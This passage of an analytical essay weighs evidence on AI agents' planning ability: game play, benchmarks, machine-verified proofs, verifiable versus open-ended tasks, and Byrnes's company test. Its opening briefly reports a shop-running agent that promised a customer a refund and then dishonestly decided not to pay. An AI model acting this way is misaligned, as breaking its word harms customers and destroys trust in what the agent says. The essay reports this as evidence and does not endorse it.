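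That agent did sometimes plan, in the narrow sense of comparing predicted consequences before acting. For example, after promising a customer a small refund, it weighed the cost of paying against the risk of a complaint and dishonestly decided not to pay.

Long video games also require plans that change along the way. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a game that takes children tens of hours, after more than 800 hours of play. A second run took half that time. A programmer had given the agent a text map of the squares it could walk on and set up extra copies of the model to find routes and solve boulder puzzles. Google reported that once the record of play grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of forming new plans.

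The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 removes the advantage of having read about a game. It consists of small grid games without instructions, so the player has to try actions to learn what they do and what counts as winning. Of the tests discussed here, it comes closest to Byrnes's list, because the player has to build a model of an unfamiliar world, predict with it and choose actions at the same time.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% is strong evidence that the best models can plan even where they haven't memorised what to do. But the games are short compared with a year of running a shop, and the grid doesn't change while the player is thinking.

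### Proofs as long plans

The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence about the depth of planning. A proof of a major theorem is hierarchical almost by definition. The theorem follows from several large statements, each of which follows from smaller ones, down to steps that a computer can check. When a small statement turns out to be false, the mathematician has to find another way to prove the statement above it, and may have to give up the whole strategy. An AI system that helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis must have been part of a process that handled such failures many times.

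In other respects, planning is unusually easy in mathematics. The problem doesn't change while the system is thinking. A wrong turn wastes only computing time, because the system can go back to an earlier point, and a proof checker can reject an invalid step with certainty. The walker at the fence has none of these advantages, since each wrong turn leaves less time before closing. With enough computing power, a system could also try thousands of poor strategies and publish the one that worked. The finished proof would have the same hierarchy whether one process had planned it or software had assembled it from successful fragments. For the November results, people also chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies, so they did part of the highest-level planning.

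### When nobody can check the answer

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. When their group tested leading agents by having them do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply.

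METR has begun to test this itself. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On designing evaluations, however, METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year ago were clearly below it. The gap between these tasks and verifiable ones can still grow if models improve faster on the verifiable ones.

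In OpenAI's internal figures, agents' success rates depend heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for *inference*, the software that runs a trained model. The results of those coding tasks are not especially hard to check, so the division between verifiable and open-ended work can't fully explain the differences in success.

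The writer Ramez Naam uses the same data to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), that METR's picture is badly misleading. Naam compares the lengths of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, an estimate on METR's scale is 33 times as long as the figure from work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one from Google. By Naam's numbers, OpenAI's staff could count on 80% success in September only for tasks of about 12 minutes.

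Naam reconstructed those METR-scale figures from a general index of benchmark results, so they aren't METR's measurements. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a fifth of the jobs that employees hand over can't be done as stated, even a perfect agent would never succeed on more than 80% of them, whatever their length. Naam discusses this objection but doesn't think it is enough to defend the forecasts. At the least, the data show that a long time horizon on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to ordinary research work.

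Agents struggle with open-ended tasks at least partly because they are poor at evaluating outcomes. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which takes no long plan. LeCun's machine and the brain as Byrnes describes it both need a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. The machine has a cost module for this, and the brain has valence. On a software task, the agent can use the tests. When it has to choose a research question, it must rely on its own judgement, and if that judgement is poor, it will pursue the wrong outcome even if it searches efficiently and predicts every consequence correctly.

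### A company with no human help

Byrnes's test is very open-ended. An AI must build a company with a billion dollars in yearly revenue, without human help. He wrote early in 2026 that language models fell "wildly, comically short". If people were like today's AI, he suggests, we could do narrow parts of running a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign the tasks and hold the project together.

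The vending-machine results give him some support, since an agent that makes an eighth of what a good strategy would earn from one simulated machine is not close to building a large company. But the full test is a poor way to detect planning because it requires so much else: judgement about products and people, years of learning from mistakes, customers and banks willing to deal with the agent, a legal way to sign contracts, and luck. Nearly every human founder fails the test, and we don't conclude that they can't plan.

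An agent's failure on Byrnes's test is very little evidence that it plans badly, although a success would be very convincing evidence that it plans well. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an agent with excellent planning would succeed in one attempt out of a thousand, and an agent without it never would. Someone who starts with even odds that an agent plans well, and then sees it fail once, should lower their estimate from 50% to 49.97%. If they saw it succeed, they could be sure that it plans well.

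The way an agent fails could show which ability it lacks. If it keeps making sensible plans but loses track of them after a month, it lacks memory. If it sticks to a plan after its own sales figures show that the plan is failing, it lacks flexibility. If it predicts its results well but pursues a product that nobody wants, it lacks judgement. An experimenter could run the same simulated company several times, giving the agent a good strategy in one run, perfect records in another and an expert's verdict on each option in a third. The kind of help that raised profits most would point to the missing ability.

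### Whose plan is it?

All of this evidence shows whether a system can do a job, but not how it does it. An agent that repairs a program in 50 steps may have predicted the effects of each change, followed a routine from training, or tried things until the tests passed. METR's tasks can't distinguish between these methods, and trial and error works particularly well with software because an agent can undo most mistakes. If researchers made some mistakes permanent and limited the number of test runs, the success rate of an agent that predicts consequences would fall less than that of an agent that relies on trial and error.

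The planning may also take place outside the model. METR's scaffolds include ReAct, a simple loop in which the model writes some reasoning, gives a command and reads the result. The loop contains no plan, so the model deserves most of the credit for a success. In the million-move Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, people had already broken the task into single moves, and the model only had to apply a rule. The Pokémon agent was in between, because the model decided where to go next but the programmer had decided that it needed a map and a route-finder. All of these can count on the one-system reading, but only the model's own contribution counts on the one-network reading.

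People also contribute to the plan, often before the agent starts. The person who writes a METR task chooses a goal that is achievable, worth pursuing and possible to check, and removes everything irrelevant. These choices form the top level of a hierarchical plan, which can be the hardest level to get right in ordinary work.

This division of labour is explicit at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. They help the agents roughly as the angels do in Byrnes's comparison, though the agents now need that help no more than once every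 few days on some tasks, and every few minutes on others.
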